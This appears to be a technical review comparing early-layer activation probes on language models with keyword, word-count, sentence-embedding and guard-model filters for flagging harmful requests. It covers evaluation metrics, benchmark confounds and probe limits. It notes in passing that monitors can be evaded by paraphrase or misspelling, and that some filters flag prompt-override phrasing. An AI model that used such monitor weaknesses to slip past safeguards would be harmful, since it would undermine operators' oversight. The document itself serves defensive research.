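# Shallow-layer activation monitors against keyword and embedding filters for harmful requests

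## The monitors being compared and how they are scored

A harmful-request monitor is a program that estimates whether a user's message to a language model asks for help in doing harm. Companies that run language models use monitors to block such messages, pass them to a stricter check or log them for review. Developers also train the models to refuse, and monitors are meant as a backup for when that training fails. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes input and output filtering as the most widely used defence in production.

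Some monitors use only the text. Others use activations, the numbers that a language model computes as it processes the text. A small classifier that takes activations as input is called a probe. Because the model has already related the words to one another, its activations may carry information about meaning that word counts lack. However, if harmful requests tend to have a recognisable vocabulary, a probe may only be detecting words indirectly. This concern is greater for early layers, where the model has done little to combine the words. But a probe on an early layer could classify a prompt before the model has finished processing it.

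### One request through six monitors

"How can I kill a Python process?" is a routine question from a programmer who wants to stop a running program written in the Python language. The test suite *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs it with an unsafe counterpart about how to "kill a person".

A keyword filter checks the text against a list of words or patterns. It flags both questions if "kill" is on the list and passes both otherwise. A longer pattern such as "kill a person" would separate them, but someone has to think of every such pattern in advance. To detect attempts to override a model's instructions, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses a small set of these flags, including mentions of the system prompt and phrases telling the model to disregard its rules. The filter needs no model and takes almost no computation to run.

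A word-count classifier turns a request into a list of numbers, one for each word in its vocabulary, and learns from labelled examples which words matter. The usual weighting, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), gives more weight to words that are rare across the training texts and less to words that are common. Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, then learns one weight per word, and the weighted sum determines the classification. The two example questions share "how", "can", "I", "kill" and "a", so only the weights for "Python", "process" and "person" can separate them. If "Python" and "process" never occurred in the training texts, they contribute nothing, and the harmless question gets the same score as "How can I kill a". Some variants count pairs of adjacent words. Others count short sequences of characters, so what the classifier learns from "kill"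 also applies to "killing". *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses naive Bayes, a simpler method, on counts of single words, pairs and triples.

A sentence embedding is a single vector for the whole text, produced by a separate encoder model such as MiniLM. The encoder places texts of similar meaning near each other, so "stop a running program" should land close to "kill a process" although the phrases share few words. A classifier learns to divide the vectors into harmful and harmless. The encoder has to run on every request, but it is small, and the method needs no access to the monitored model's internals. This makes the embedding classifier a demanding comparison for a probe. If it does as well as the probe, a neural representation of the text was useful, but it did not have to come from the monitored model's own activations. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work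 No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) fits both TF-IDF and embedding classifiers alongside its probes.

A probe needs more explanation, because it depends on how a language model is built. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to what was there before. Wang and colleagues write this for token t at layer l as

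h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is the activation that a probe uses. In Llama-3.1-8B, each activation consists of 4,096 numbers.

Attention in these models lets a token's activation depend only on that token and earlier ones. In the two example questions, the activations for "How can I kill a" are therefore identical at every layer, and the questions' activations first differ at "Python" and "person". A probe on the word "kill" could not distinguish the questions at any layer, so the choice of token position matters. Every probe also includes a pooling rule, which combines the activations at many positions into one vector.

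Many studies use the activation at the last token, which can draw on the entire prompt. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the last eight tokens. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, mostly takes the maximum of each coordinate over all the prompt's tokens. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes linear probes and also attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each position. Llorente-Saguer compared maximum and last-token pooling in four small chat models and found directions for "harmful" about 73° apart (90° would mean they had nothing in common). Both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts well. A probe therefore finds a direction that works for one way of collecting activations,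 and that direction need not be the model's own representation of harm.

Once pooling has produced a single vector h, the usual probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation in h, and b is an offset. The dot product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid then converts the sum, including the offset, into a probability between 0 and 1, with a sum of zero giving one half. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. A simpler method sets w to the average activation of harmful prompts minus the average activation of harmless ones, without fitting it. With either method, the score changes only when h moves along w. Tsatsos points out that his word-count classifier is the same kind of classifier as his probe, with counts in place of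 activations, so a difference between them comes from the input and not the learning method.

For the Python question, the probe uses one dot product with the activations at the chosen layer, which the model must compute anyway to answer. Whether the score is low depends on whether those activations already reflect that the thing to be killed is a program.

A guard model is a separate language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Well-known examples are Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, which have seven to nine billion parameters each. A guard model gets the same text as a keyword filter but runs a full language model on it, so it needs more compute than the other monitors. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM Safety From Within* that leading guard models use only the representation at their last layer, so comparing a guard model with a shallow probe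 is partly a comparison of one network's last layer with another's early layers.

An output classifier judges the model's reply, so it can run only after the model has written some of it. If the model answers the Python question with the command for stopping a program, the reply is obviously harmless, even though the question contains the word "kill". Probes can also judge replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies the logistic formula above to each token's activations as the model writes, and smooths the result over consecutive tokens so that one odd value does not flag a whole exchange. A monitor can therefore be both a probe, because its input is activations, and an output classifier, because it judges the reply.

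### What counts as shallow, and what counts as harmful

A shallow layer is one in the first third of the model's depth, such as the first ten layers of a 32-layer model. This cutoff is arbitrary, and published work uses various cutoffs or none. Wang and colleagues compare the first, middle and last layers. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, define only "late" layers, as the final third. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) places its probes at about two-thirds of depth, on the ground that a linear classifier separates malicious from benign prompts best there. Results from that region provide little evidence about shallow layers. In the title of Lee and Kondor's *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), "shallow" refers to the simplicity of the classifier, not the layer.

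In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) writes the correct harm label for a request as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text, I is the intent behind it and C is the context, such as whether the user has authorisation. A monitor with only the prompt cannot verify intent or context. Someone adapting malware for an attack and someone analysing it after one may use the same technical terms, and a false claim of authorisation looks just like a true one. Schwarz therefore labels the expressed request. In this narrower sense, intent is the action the text asks for, regardless of the user's private aims, and topic is what the text is about.

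The two "kill" questions are a weak test of intent because one concerns computing and the other concerns people, so a monitor that detected only topic would classify both correctly. Distinguishing a request to deploy malware from a request to analyse it is harder, since the topic stays the same and only the requested action changes. A matched pair is two requests built this way, one harmful and one harmless, with the same topic and similar wording.

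### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A keyword filter gives a yes or a no. The other monitors can give a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a request is flagged. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. A keyword filter without a score has a single pair of rates, so a fair comparison sets the other monitor's threshold to match the filter's FPR.

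The most common summary in the research literature is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, an AUROC of 0.94 means that the harmful request scores higher in 9,400 of the 10,000 possible pairs, if there are no ties.

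A monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 can still perform poorly on live traffic. Most users are harmless and will not tolerate many false alarms, so the usual measure is TPR at 1% FPR, the share of harmful requests the monitor catches when it flags 1% of harmless ones. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests formed two normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Tsatsos gives the relation AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.94 then corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2. To flag only 1% of harmless requests, the threshold must sit 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. This is slightly above the harmful mean, so the monitor would miss more than half of the harmful requests.

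Actual monitors can do worse than the bell curves predict. Sim and Park tested probes in nine models on seven safety benchmarks, and the best single-layer probe averaged an AUROC of 0.941 and a TPR of 0.341 at 1% FPR. Llorente-Saguer measured similar values for Google's guard model ShieldGemma, with an AUROC of 0.939 and a TPR of 0.304 at the same FPR. TPR at 1% FPR can also distinguish monitors with similar AUROCs. Two ways of fitting a direction in Llorente-Saguer's experiments reached AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975, but at 1% FPR one caught 80% of the harmful prompts and the other 71%.

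Even a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) may be too lenient, because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 80% of harmful requests at a 1% FPR raises on average 0.8 true flags and about 10 false ones per 1,000 requests, so about 7% of its flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.08%, which is one false alarm per 1,250 harmless prompts on average. Many test sets are smaller than that. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so each false alarm moves the FPR by 0.4 percentage points, and the true-positive rate at 1% FPR depends on the two or three harmless prompts with the highest scores.

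Matched pairs also allow a measure called pair ranking, the share of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher than its harmless partner. A monitor can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor filter. For example, if one pair scores 0.9 (harmful) and 0.7 (harmless) and another scores 0.5 and 0.3, both pairs are in the right order. But any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 0.5 also flags the harmless one at 0.7, and the AUROC over all four requests is 0.75. Schwarz's study therefore reports pair ranking, AUROC and the error rates at a fixed threshold separately.

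### The recurring test sets

Six collections of prompts come up again and again in this literature:

- AdvBench has 520 harmful instructions, phrased directly.
- HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text only; Llorente-Saguer's tests use its 200 "standard" behaviours.
- JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), has 100 harmful behaviours and 100 benign ones on the same topics, so that "Outline a business model for a fake charity" has a counterpart about businesses that misused donations.
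- Alpaca is a large set of ordinary instructions, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy, and serves as the harmless class.
- XSTest has 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary and 200 unsafe prompts that Röttger and colleagues made from them by minimal edits.
- OR-Bench, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), has 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are safe, including a hard subset of roughly 1,000, and about 600 toxic prompts.

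Pairing AdvBench with Alpaca is common but risky. Llorente-Saguer noticed that AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts almost never do, so a classifier that used only the final punctuation mark reached an AUROC above 0.99. He strips the punctuation before any analysis. A classifier can also exploit differences in vocabulary and phrasing, which are harder to remove.

The harmful sets also overlap in origin. HarmBench's standard behaviours are modelled on earlier collections, including AdvBench, and *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that JailbreakBench takes some of its items from AdvBench and HarmBench. Good results on HarmBench and JailbreakBench are therefore weaker evidence that a probe trained on AdvBench generalises than they would be if the three sets were independent.

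OR-Bench has a different weakness, which is that some prompts labeled safe may be toxic. A language model, Mixtral, wrote toxic prompts and rewrote each into five supposedly safe ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were still toxic, about 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be toxic. The share could be higher in the hard subset, which contains prompts that several leading models of the time refused, because models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts. Some of a monitor's apparent false alarms on that subset may therefore be correct.

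### What it would take to beat a baseline

Whether shallow-layer probes are worth using depends on whether they detect more than a text-only classifier, whether probes on later layers do better than probes on early ones, and whether the gain holds on data from a source not used in training.

A probe beats a text-only baseline if, after both are trained on the same examples, it catches more harmful requests at the same false-positive rate, by more than the statistical uncertainty. A higher AUROC alone is weaker evidence. The training examples must match because word-count classifiers need many of them. In Lee and Kondor's experiments, a TF-IDF classifier for toxicity scored an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts and 0.836 with 500, so a study that gives the baseline too few examples can make the probe look better than it is. Probes and baselines should also be tuned the same way,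 as in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, which applies one selection rule to the settings of its probes and text classifiers.

The test prompts must be hard enough for the monitors' scores to differ. Lee and Kondor found that TF-IDF alone reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). When word patterns alone can score that high, a probe's score of 0.98 is no evidence that it detects intent. XSTest and matched pairs are more informative because the same alarming words or topic appear in both harmful and harmless prompts.

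Comparing depths requires varying only the layer while keeping the model, training data and pooling rule the same. It also requires choosing any "best" layer without looking at the test results, because the highest of 32 scores is partly luck. Tsatsos selects the layer on the training prompts alone, and Llorente-Saguer on a separate validation set. A shallow probe has to beat the word-count and embedding classifiers with its own score, so a good result at a layer two-thirds of the way up does not count in its favour.

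The test on unseen data withholds an entire dataset from training and then measures performance on it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, does this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets are wholly malicious and five wholly benign, so a classifier can score well by learning to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Holding out random prompts would not expose this, since the rest of the same dataset would still be in the training data. The threshold should also come from the training data, because an operator cannot reset it for each new kind of request. Schwarz, for instance, fixes it at the value that catches about 95% of a set of harmful AdvBench prompts and does not change it afterwards.

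If an activation monitor and the baseline score the same, the baseline is preferable. A word-count classifier works with any model, including one whose activations the operator cannot obtain, and anyone can inspect its weights to see why it flagged a request.

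## What a linear classifier can read at each depth

The shallowest activations a monitor can use are token embeddings, the vectors a language model looks up for each token before its first layer runs. A linear probe on the mean of these vectors classifies a request only by how often each token appears in it. Anything more that a probe detects at a later layer must come from the computation in the layers in between.

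### Before the first layer, a probe scores words

Let e_1, …, e_n be the embeddings of the n tokens in a prompt. Mean pooling averages them, and the probe takes the dot product of the average with its weights w. The dot product of a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so

w · (e_1 + … + e_n)/n = (w·e_1 + … + w·e_n)/n

The right-hand side is an average of scores, one per token. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so each token, such as "bomb" or "alarm", has a fixed score w·e. If we group repeated tokens, the average becomes a sum over the vocabulary of each token's score times its share of the prompt. Logistic regression on word frequencies has the same form. The shallowest possible activation monitor is therefore a keyword scorer with learned scores, and word order has no effect on it.

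*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines mean-pooled probes by this average of per-token scores, and the identity holds at every layer. After the first layer, however, a token's vector, and therefore its score, also depends on the tokens before it.

The match with a word-count classifier is not exact. A word-count classifier can give each word any weight, but a probe on Llama-3.1-8B must score about 128,000 tokens with only 4,096 weights, so tokens with similar embeddings get similar scores. This can help because a probe trained on prompts containing "bomb" may also give "grenade" a high score, while a word-count classifier whose training data lacked "grenade" ignores it. The probe also scores tokens rather than whole words, so a misspelling that splits a word into unfamiliar pieces changes the score.

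### Four requests that no word score can separate

Suppose an operator treats keeping a smoke alarm disabled as harmful, because it endangers the people in the building. The four requests below have equal length, and we assume each word is one token. S is the total score of the parts they share, A is the score of "smoke alarm", B of "time bomb", D of "disabled" and R of "running".

| Request | Label | Total score |
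|---|---|---|
| How do I keep a smoke alarm disabled? | harmful | S + A + D |
| How do I keep a time bomb running? | harmful | S + B + R |
| How do I keep a smoke alarm running? | harmless | S + A + R |
| How do I keep a time bomb disabled? | harmless | S + B + D |

Because the lengths are equal, dividing by length changes nothing, and a correct classifier needs some threshold θ for which

S + A + D > θ
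S + B + R > θ
S + A + R < θ
S + B + D < θ

Adding the two harmful inequalities gives 2S + A + B + D + R > 2θ. Adding the two harmless ones gives 2S + A + B + D + R < 2θ. These cannot both be true, so no choice of word scores satisfies all four inequalities, however much training data the classifier has.

A threshold can still classify three of the four requests correctly, but the AUROC over the four is exactly 0.5, no better than chance, for any weights. This is because the two harmful scores have the same sum as the two harmless ones, so one pair must lie between the other two scores or coincide with them. A probe that uses the difference between class averages does even worse, because the two average embeddings are identical and their difference is zero.

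The proof doesn't apply to a classifier that counts pairs of adjacent words, because "alarm disabled" and "bomb running" are such pairs. But the classifier has to learn each pair separately, and it misses a pair when another word comes between the two, as in "alarm permanently disabled".

Each of these requests is harmful if it contains exactly one of "disabled" and "bomb", a pattern called exclusive or (XOR). No single word helps predict the label. Most real requests are easier to classify. "Bomb" probably occurs more often in harmful requests than in harmless ones, and a word score can use that.

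### What pooling changes

A last-token probe placed before the first layer reads only that token's embedding. All four requests end in a question mark, so the probe gives them the same score. This is normal in chat models, because the chat format puts the same closing tokens after every user message. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the last token to sort prompts into normal, malicious and jailbreak. On the embeddings, their linear classifier scored 0.313 in all ten chat models they tested, as one would expect from a classifier that receives the same input every time, and accuracy rose only after layers had run.

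Without the chat format, the last token can differ between prompts for trivial reasons. A last-token probe on raw embeddings could separate AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly by whether the prompts end in a full stop, which Llorente-Saguer removes. Tsatsos averages over eight tokens, and a linear probe on that average at the embedding stage would amount to scoring the words at the end of the prompt. Both Tsatsos and Llorente-Saguer start after the first layer, however, so neither measures how well word scores alone would work.

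Maximum pooling differs because taking a maximum is not additive. Suppose one coordinate of the embeddings is high for "alarm" and "disabled" and low for the other words, while another is high for "bomb" and "running". Each harmful request then has one high maximum, and each harmless request has two. A probe with negative weights on both coordinates separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones, so a max-pooled probe on embeddings can do more than add up keyword scores. It still ignores word order, and a probe that uses such coordinates for these words may have nothing comparable for "brake" and "loosened".

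The proof also applies to attention probes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* gives a form in which each token has a positive weight a_t and a value v_t, and the score is the weighted average of the values. Before the first layer, both numbers depend only on the token. The score exceeds θ exactly when the sum of a_t(v_t − θ) over all tokens is positive. For a fixed θ, each token again contributes a fixed amount to the sum, so the four inequalities contradict each other as before.

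### How a layer combines words

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) breaks the attention step down into heads, which work in parallel. At the word "running" in the request about the time bomb, a head compares the vector for "running" with the vector for each token up to that point and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each token's vector by a matrix and adds the weighted average of the results to the residual stream at "running". If the head gives "bomb" a high weight, the activation at "running" carries information about both words.

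Copying alone does not solve the problem. Elhage and colleagues note that with frozen attention weights, the output of a one-layer, attention-only model is a linear function of its tokens. Each activation would still be a sum of separate contributions from words, and the contradiction would remain. But the weights depend on the product of two tokens' vectors, so how much "running" copies from another word depends on both words, and it can copy more from "bomb" than from "alarm".

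The MLP provides a more direct way. Suppose the attention step has put four numbers into the activation at the final word, one each for "alarm", "bomb", "disabled" and "running". Each number is 1 if its word is present and 0 if not. One neuron computes max(0, bomb + running − 1), which is 1 only if both words are present. Another computes max(0, alarm + disabled − 1). Their sum is 1 for both harmful requests and 0 for both harmless ones. The MLP adds these outputs to the residual stream, where a linear probe can use them.

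One layer is therefore enough in principle. A trained model may not compute a given combination that early, though, because training rewards it for predicting text and a layer has limited capacity. Elhage and colleagues studied a one-layer model without MLPs that illustrates such limits. A head that made both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely also made "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The head handled the preposition and the noun separately, much as a word score treats "alarm" and "disabled" separately. With more layers, a head can use what earlier heads have already combined.

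Which pooling rule works also depends on the token position where a layer represents the combined information. A last-token probe can use the information only if attention carries it to the end of the prompt. Mean pooling divides a signal at one token by the length of the prompt, so the signal is weak in long prompts. Maximum pooling preserves the signal unless another token has a higher value on the same coordinate.

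Studies of BERT, an older 12-layer text encoder, give some idea of how quickly this happens. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) averaged the token vectors at each layer and trained classifiers on the averages. Accuracy at detecting a sentence's tense, which is often visible in a single verb, was 0.87 at layer 1 and never rose above 0.89. Accuracy at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, which is impossible from word counts, rose from 0.57 at layer 1, close to guessing, to 0.87 by layer 4 and 0.91 by layer 7. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), probes trained to identify which of four grammatical patterns a sentence followed went from chance at layer 1 to above 90% accuracy at layer 2.

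Shallow layers can thus hold more than word identity. However, these layer numbers do not apply to harm detection in a chat model. BERT's attention covers the words after a token as well as those before it, and grammar may be easier to compute than the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one.

### Why a sentence embedding is not a shallow baseline

Like a keyword filter or a word count, an encoder such as MiniLM needs only the text, but it has its own stack of attention and MLP layers, six or twelve in common versions. The token vectors it averages into a sentence embedding therefore already reflect the whole sentence. The BERT averages that revealed swapped words came from the same kind of computation.

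A sentence embedding may beat a probe on layer 3 of a large model because the embedding passes through more layers. That result would count against using the probe, but it would not show that word counts are enough. An encoder trained on similarity of meaning also may not separate intent from topic. It might place the two smoke-alarm requests close together because they are about the same thing.

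### Readable is not the same as used

Information is linearly readable at a layer if some linear classifier can recover it from the activations there. A linear probe can recover features the model does not use, although *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, reports a common belief that linear probes reveal features the model uses, while more complex classifiers may infer features it does not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. In synthetic experiments for *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with no bearing on the model's task.

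The four requests form an XOR pattern. Contributors to an online discussion, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, debate results in which probes on Llama-2-13B recovered the XOR of two features that the model had no obvious reason to combine. One explanation is interference, in which the model computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe picks up the difference. If so, a probe could separate the four requests at a layer where the model represents nothing like harm. The effect may not be general, because one contributor's attempt on another model and dataset reached only 75% accuracy, which a probe can get by detecting whether at least one feature is present.

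Testing whether a model uses what a probe detects requires changing the activations and observing the output. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) did this on simple tasks with six Pythia models, which were released with snapshots from throughout training. Probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.99 from the earliest snapshot. Yet in 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, pushing activations along the probe's direction had no more effect on the answer than pushing them in random directions. The push was weak and applied at only one layer, so the models may have used the information in some other form. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke activations into smaller features and found that those best aligned with a truth probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

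A monitor only needs harmful requests to be distinguishable in a model's activations, so an operator can still detect them when the model no longer acts on that information. Llorente-Saguer's probes worked almost equally well on versions of four chat models edited to stop refusing, with AUROCs within 0.003 of those for the unedited models. A good score does not show that the model recognises harm, or that the probe will work wherever the model refuses.

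In practice, a probe may rely on vocabulary alone if that is enough to separate its training classes, even at layers where combinations of words are readable. This is possible because the residual stream is a running sum that starts with the token embedding, so the probe's score at a later layer is a word score plus contributions from the layers up to that point. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this, called a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and test whether a probe can learn those labels too. If it can, high accuracy on the real task may also come from memorising words.

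Harmful and harmless prompts can also differ in ways that nobody notices. Zhou and colleagues took their harmful prompts from existing test sets and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the harmless ones. As a check, they trained classifiers to tell the two models' harmless questions apart. Accuracy averaged about 95% across layers, although the topics were very similar. The Claude questions were longer, at 14 tokens on average against 10, but Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether length explained the accuracy. If a classifier can use activations to identify which model wrote a harmless question, it may also be able to identify which prompts came from a harmful test set. Their high accuracies in early layers are therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that models learn ethical concepts in pre-training.

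### What the later evidence can test

Classifiers based on word counts, shallow probes and deep probes should all score well if harmful and harmless prompts use different vocabularies. Deeper layers may still improve accuracy, as in *NeuroBreak* (2025), where it rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. However, average accuracy does not show whether the gain came from combining information across words.

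A word-count classifier should do poorly on matched pairs, though it may beat chance because the words that differ within a pair may be informative. If early layers combine the action with its object, a probe in the first third of the model should beat the word-count classifier on these pairs. If only later layers combine them, probe accuracy on the pairs should rise with depth, even where accuracy on ordinary benchmarks is flat.

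Changing the vocabulary, through a new dataset, a paraphrase or a misspelling, tests what the probe learned. If it mostly learned scores for individual words, it should fail along with the word-count classifier. A probe that uses combinations of words should lose less accuracy. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) provides some evidence that probes can keep an advantage. In that paper, a TF-IDF classifier trained on synthetic conversations did clearly worse than an attention probe on the evaluation datasets.

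## Probes against word counts and sentence embeddings on ordinary benchmarks

Researchers usually test a harmful-request probe by mixing harmful and harmless prompts, training the probe on most of the mixture and testing it on the rest, so the training and test prompts come from the same sources. Probes nearly always score well on such tests, but so do much simpler classifiers.

### Naive Bayes on the same prompts

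Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used seven sets of harmful prompts, including AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and BeaverTailsEval, and four sets of harmless ones: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain instructions, and SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions, which contain factual questions. Each experiment paired one harmful set with one harmless set, took at most 500 prompts from each and held back 20% for testing. The models were chat versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with between 4 and 72 billion parameters.

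The probe was a support vector machine, a standard classifier that places a boundary between two classes. It took the last-layer activation at the last token as input, and its accuracy was above 98% for every combination of model and datasets.

The text-only baseline was naive Bayes, on the same splits, with counts of single words, pairs or triples. Naive Bayes compares how often each word occurs in the two classes. If word i occurs n_i times in a prompt, the score is

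log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ n_i · log [P(word i | harmful) / P(word i | harmless)]

and the classifier flags the prompt if the score is above zero. Each word has a fixed weight, as it does for a mean-pooled probe before the first layer. Word order matters only within the pairs and triples. This classifier reached accuracies between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95.

The probes may still have been slightly better. With 500 prompts from each set, the test set has 200 prompts, so 98% accuracy means four errors and 95% means ten. But the standard error of a 95% accuracy on 200 prompts is about 1.5 percentage points, so a three-point gap on one pair of datasets is weak evidence of a real difference. Accuracy also depends on how balanced the classes are. MaliciousInstruct, another of the harmful sets, has only 100 prompts. If 500 Alpaca prompts make up the other class, a classifier that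 labels every prompt harmless is right 83% of the time. An accuracy of 84% would barely improve on that, though it would be respectable on a balanced pair.

Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that probes may rely on surface patterns. The comparison shows that word counts are enough for these datasets, but it does not show what the probes used, because two classifiers can agree for different reasons. Their stronger evidence comes from prompts in which they replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure. The probes still flagged most of these prompts.

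The high scores also do not depend on safety training. On BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca, probes on three base models, which were not trained to refuse, scored 99.2% to 99.6%, about the same as probes on the chat versions. This fits the idea that vocabulary is enough to produce these scores, although a base model could also represent harm without learning to refuse.

### A full stop is enough to separate AdvBench from Alpaca

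The final punctuation that Llorente-Saguer strips shows how little a classifier needs to separate AdvBench from Alpaca. In his copies of the data, it ends every AdvBench prompt and about 0.1% of Alpaca prompts. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 to prompts with final punctuation and 0 to the rest. A random AdvBench prompt then scores higher than a random Alpaca prompt 99.9% of the time and ties with it 0.1% of the time, so

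AUROC = 0.999 + 0.001/2 = 0.9995

The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is 100%, so the stricter measure does not reveal the problem either.

An AUROC of 0.99 on this pair is therefore no evidence that a probe detects harm, or even vocabulary, unless the researchers first removed the punctuation. The chat format does not solve this, because attention can copy information about the punctuation to the closing tokens.

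The cue has to be removed before training as well as before testing. A probe trained on prompts that contain it may learn little else, and would then miss harmful prompts from other sources. In Llorente-Saguer's copies of HarmBench and JailbreakBench, no prompt ends in punctuation.

The confound may also have affected the comparison with naive Bayes. Wang and colleagues paired AdvBench with Alpaca and did not mention removing punctuation. They counted words with CountVectorizer, which ignores punctuation by default. Their probes could therefore probably use the full stop when their naive Bayes classifier could not, which may account for some of the probes' lead on this pair.

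Llorente-Saguer's probes, fitted on 100 prompts per class with the punctuation removed, still averaged an AUROC of 0.992 on AdvBench against Alpaca across 12 models. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, had an AUROC below 0.78 on his full evaluation set, so unusual text in general does not explain the probes' result. But he did not train a word-count classifier, so the 0.992 could still come from vocabulary, such as AdvBench's frequent mentions of crimes and weapons.

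### The partial-input test

Both examples need the same check, which Tsatsos traces to work by Gururangan and colleagues (2018) on a different problem. Their task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier given only the second sentence did far better than chance, because the people who wrote those sentences had left cues in them, such as "nobody" in many contradictions. A high score on that data was therefore weak evidence that a model had compared the two sentences.

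The partial-input test applies this idea to any classifier. Before concluding that a probe detects what a request asks for, researchers train a second classifier on input that should not be enough to determine this, such as word counts, prompt length or the final character. If the second classifier does almost as well as the probe, the dataset cannot show that the probe detects anything beyond that input.

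*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) scores the test as the probe's peak accuracy minus the accuracy of the strongest baseline. One baseline always guesses the most common class. Another is a TF-IDF classifier on words and word pairs. A third uses simple text features, including length, counts of capitalised words, digits and commas, and whether the text ends in a question mark. These features matter because TF-IDF normally ignores punctuation and would miss a cue like AdvBench's full stop.

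If a classifier that sees only part of the input scores high, the dataset doesn't require detecting intent, though the probe may still detect it. A low score is more useful but not conclusive, because the probe may exploit a cue that nobody tested.

The model computes its activations from the text, so they contain no facts about the request that the text lacks, even when a probe on them clearly outperforms word counts. The model adds computation, which a separate encoder could also do. Activations have a more specific advantage when the label depends on the monitored model, for instance on whether it will comply, because they also reflect that model's weights.

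### How often words give the label away

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) examined 26 public safety datasets for a word-count check and could score a TF-IDF classifier on 14 of them. It put all items from the same conversation or template into the same fold to keep near-copies of test items out of the training data. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14 datasets.

A probe cannot improve on a word-count baseline with an AUROC of 1.00. At 0.70, the words help but a good monitor could do much better, so a probe's score would be informative. XSTest is close to the second case, since Tsatsos obtained an AUROC of only 0.679 from single words and 0.508, close to guessing, from prompt length.

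A probe may also need fewer labels. On some of the public datasets in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a last-token probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more with 32 labelled examples. A word-count classifier can learn little from so few. An operator who has only a few examples of a new kind of misuse might therefore prefer a probe, even where word counts would match it given more labels. But the probe could still be detecting topic rather than harm, even if it learns from fewer examples.

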